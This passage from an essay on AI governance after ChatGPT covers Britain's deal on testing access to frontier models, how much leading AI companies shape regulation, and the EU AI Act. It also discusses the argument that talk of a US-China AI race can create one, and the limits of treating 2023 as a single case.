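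After Sunak announced that the leading laboratories would give Britain early or priority access to their models, his officials asked for the model weights, which would have let them study the models more deeply. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted that making it had been a mistake, according to TIME. They believed that keeping the companies friendly mattered more. The government agreed to test the models through the companies' own computers, and in return the companies promised not to keep logs of the tests.

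The best reply is that large companies often want different things and governments often overrule them. Nvidia has called export controls misguided, while Amodei has asked for tighter ones. France and Germany could not keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act. China makes developers register their models, and Biden restricted some of Nvidia's most valuable sales. Taeihagh himself says states are far from passive and a public backlash can still stop the companies.

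The shock came from OpenAI, a small company in 2022, and it frightened Google, one of the largest companies in the world. Generative AI still gave the biggest companies new opportunities, because smaller developers needed their money and computing power. There is a strong case that the biggest companies control information and access, but weaker evidence that they usually get the policy they want.

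### Was the policy window too small?

Leicht thought safety advocates had asked for too much, because the policy window was too small for "the ambitions thrown at it". He doubted that two years of effort had made comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. In Europe, advocates who wanted rules for general-purpose models had to help save the whole AI Act, so the unpopularity of the rest of it hurt them too. Elsewhere, critics portrayed demands for extensive testing as a way for the leading developers to keep out competitors.

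He would have preferred advocates to focus on protecting the testing institutes, whose recommendations would be influential once further incidents made people pay attention again.

But waiting arguably has costs too. European legislators used the opportunity to impose binding duties on developers of the most powerful models. Those duties took effect in 2025, and the European Commission left them in place when it proposed delaying other parts of the law. Britain came closer to what Leicht recommends, building a respected institute and putting off legislation. Leicht concedes that if advocates thought 2023 was their only chance, they should have pushed even harder.

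The events of 2026 support half of Leicht's forecast. The summer's break-ins created another opening, with more senior people in the industry asking for action than in 2023. But Washington's first response was a voluntary accord, so the second opening has not yet proved much larger than the first. OpenAI and Anthropic also turned to METR, a private group, to review what had gone wrong, whereas Leicht had expected government bodies to be the ones whose judgment counted at such a moment.

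### Can talk of a race create one?

Years before ChatGPT, some researchers worried that calling AI development a race was itself dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that this description was becoming more common. They accepted that it partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of researchers and China announcing its ambition to lead in AI.

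Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued more firmly, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the idea of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds that almost everyone promoting the strong version of the story is in the West. In his view, the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

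He and Loke report in The Wire China that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that most influential advisers in Beijing doubted it was close. The government wanted businesses to adopt AI to grow the economy, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build AGI. Transformer, drawing on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, adds that officials had not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as such a project would require. China's five-year plan of March 2026 did mention exploring paths to general AI, but only cautiously.

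American companies have used the threat of China to seek government money and argue against regulation. Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government, according to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in 2024 that California's AI safety bill would let China take the lead.

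*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use the idea of an arms race to discourage regulation at home and to reduce international agreements to statements of principle. If so, the talks produced modest results partly because leaders who believe they are in a race will agree only to texts that do not slow them down.

The belief that China is racing could become self-fulfilling. American leaders who hold it would restrict China's access to chips and remove rules at home. Chinese leaders would conclude that the United States wants to contain them, and would invest more. Americans would then treat that investment as proof that they were right. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence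 (AI far beyond human ability), but that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

The strongest form of this argument has several weaknesses. China's 2017 AI plan was openly competitive, and the state has large funds for AI and chips. A government can compete hard over models and chips without believing in AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said their firms are pursuing AGI, although the firms spend far less than their American rivals.

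Companies were not the only source of the cold-war framing. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes it largely to state actors and policy commentators, who see AI's military uses as a matter of national security. Transformer's article partly supports this view, since it traces American fears to China's 2017 plan and describes security officials and researchers who shaped the chip controls. Some of the research groups it holds responsible received money from Open Philanthropy, which, under a new name, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

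The evidence that the story has changed Chinese policy is thin. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, one Chinese participant complained that the American plan, with its opening line about global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules, according to Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who told Transformer about the remark. The remark illustrates how the story might affect Chinese policy, but does not show that Beijing invested more or regulated less as a result. The evidence of an effect on American policy is stronger, because lobbyists and officials have repeatedly given China as their reason for opposing rules.

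Some diplomats have also begun to resist the language of an AI race. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, France's special envoys for the Paris summit, contributed to the Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge University anthology that challenges the idea of AI as a contest that only one of two superpowers can win. At the summit, France's president had promoted investment in French AI.

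### The limits of a single case

Nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without ChatGPT. Bing's chatbot, GPT-4 and the call for a pause all followed within four months of its launch, so one cannot cleanly separate their effects. The participants also watched one another. Google reacted to OpenAI, and France reacted to the success of American companies, so the ten rows of the first table are not independent tests.

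Hindsight is another difficulty, because people study ChatGPT for what followed it. Few ask why GPT-3, which impressed specialists in 2020, led to no summit. Many of the private conversations are also known only from participants who had reputations to protect.

A rough comparison with other shocks suggests that governments may tend to race when a rival country produces the shock and to talk when their own or friendly companies do. China's government set out to compete after the victory of AlphaGo, which a Google company had built, and American leaders did the same after R1, a Chinese model. After ChatGPT, which came from an American company, Washington and London held talks about safety. American companies were also responsible for the incidents of July 2026, after which the White House arranged an accord and a dialogue with Beijing.

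This pattern resembles the explanation based on the American lead, but it depends on who surprised whom rather than the size of the gap. It rests on four events chosen after the fact, and China's mixed response to ChatGPT only partly fits it. A Chinese model that alarmed Washington and led to safety talks would count against it.
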